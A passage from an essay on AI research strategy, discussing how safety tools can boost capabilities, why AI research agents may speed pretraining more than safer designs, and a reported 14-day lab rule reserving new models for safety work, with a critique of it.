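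Steering may also make dangerous systems more capable by accident, as human feedback arguably did. For example, a world model developed to check an agent's plans could help another company's agent make better plans. Hendrycks and Woodside advised comparing safety and capability scores. This would help catch the problem, but it cannot show what a competitor will later do with a published method. Funders could reduce the risk by preferring tools that are of little use for building agents, although companies would then have less reason to adopt them.

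### If AI does the research

AI systems that do research could make it much easier to change the direction of the field. A research agent that has read the literature on both Bayesian models and neural networks would have less to relearn than a scientist who changes topic. It could also rewrite old software for modern chips and tune a neglected method as thoroughly as thousands of people have tuned deep learning. Researchers could then compare rival approaches that had received equal effort.

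But research agents will probably help the dominant approach first. They work best where a program can check the result quickly, as it can in pretraining by measuring the loss. Pachocki thinks that AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and doubts that alignment research will keep pace. Suppose agents make pretraining research ten times as fast and research on a safer design twice as fast. In one year, pretraining would advance by ten years' worth of work at the old speed, and the safer design by two. The safer design would improve faster than before but still fall a further eight years' worth of work behind.

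The outcome also depends on what the agents' owners ask them to do. Anthropic has adopted a small rule as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model more advanced than its predecessors, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. This is a form of differential technology development, since safety researchers get to use each new model first. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

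*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety work. The company could spend the two weeks fixing problems in its existing models or building an alternative to them, and the rule treats both the same. To use the wait to change direction, someone would have to reserve part of the agents' time for other designs, and at present only the companies that own the best agents can do that.
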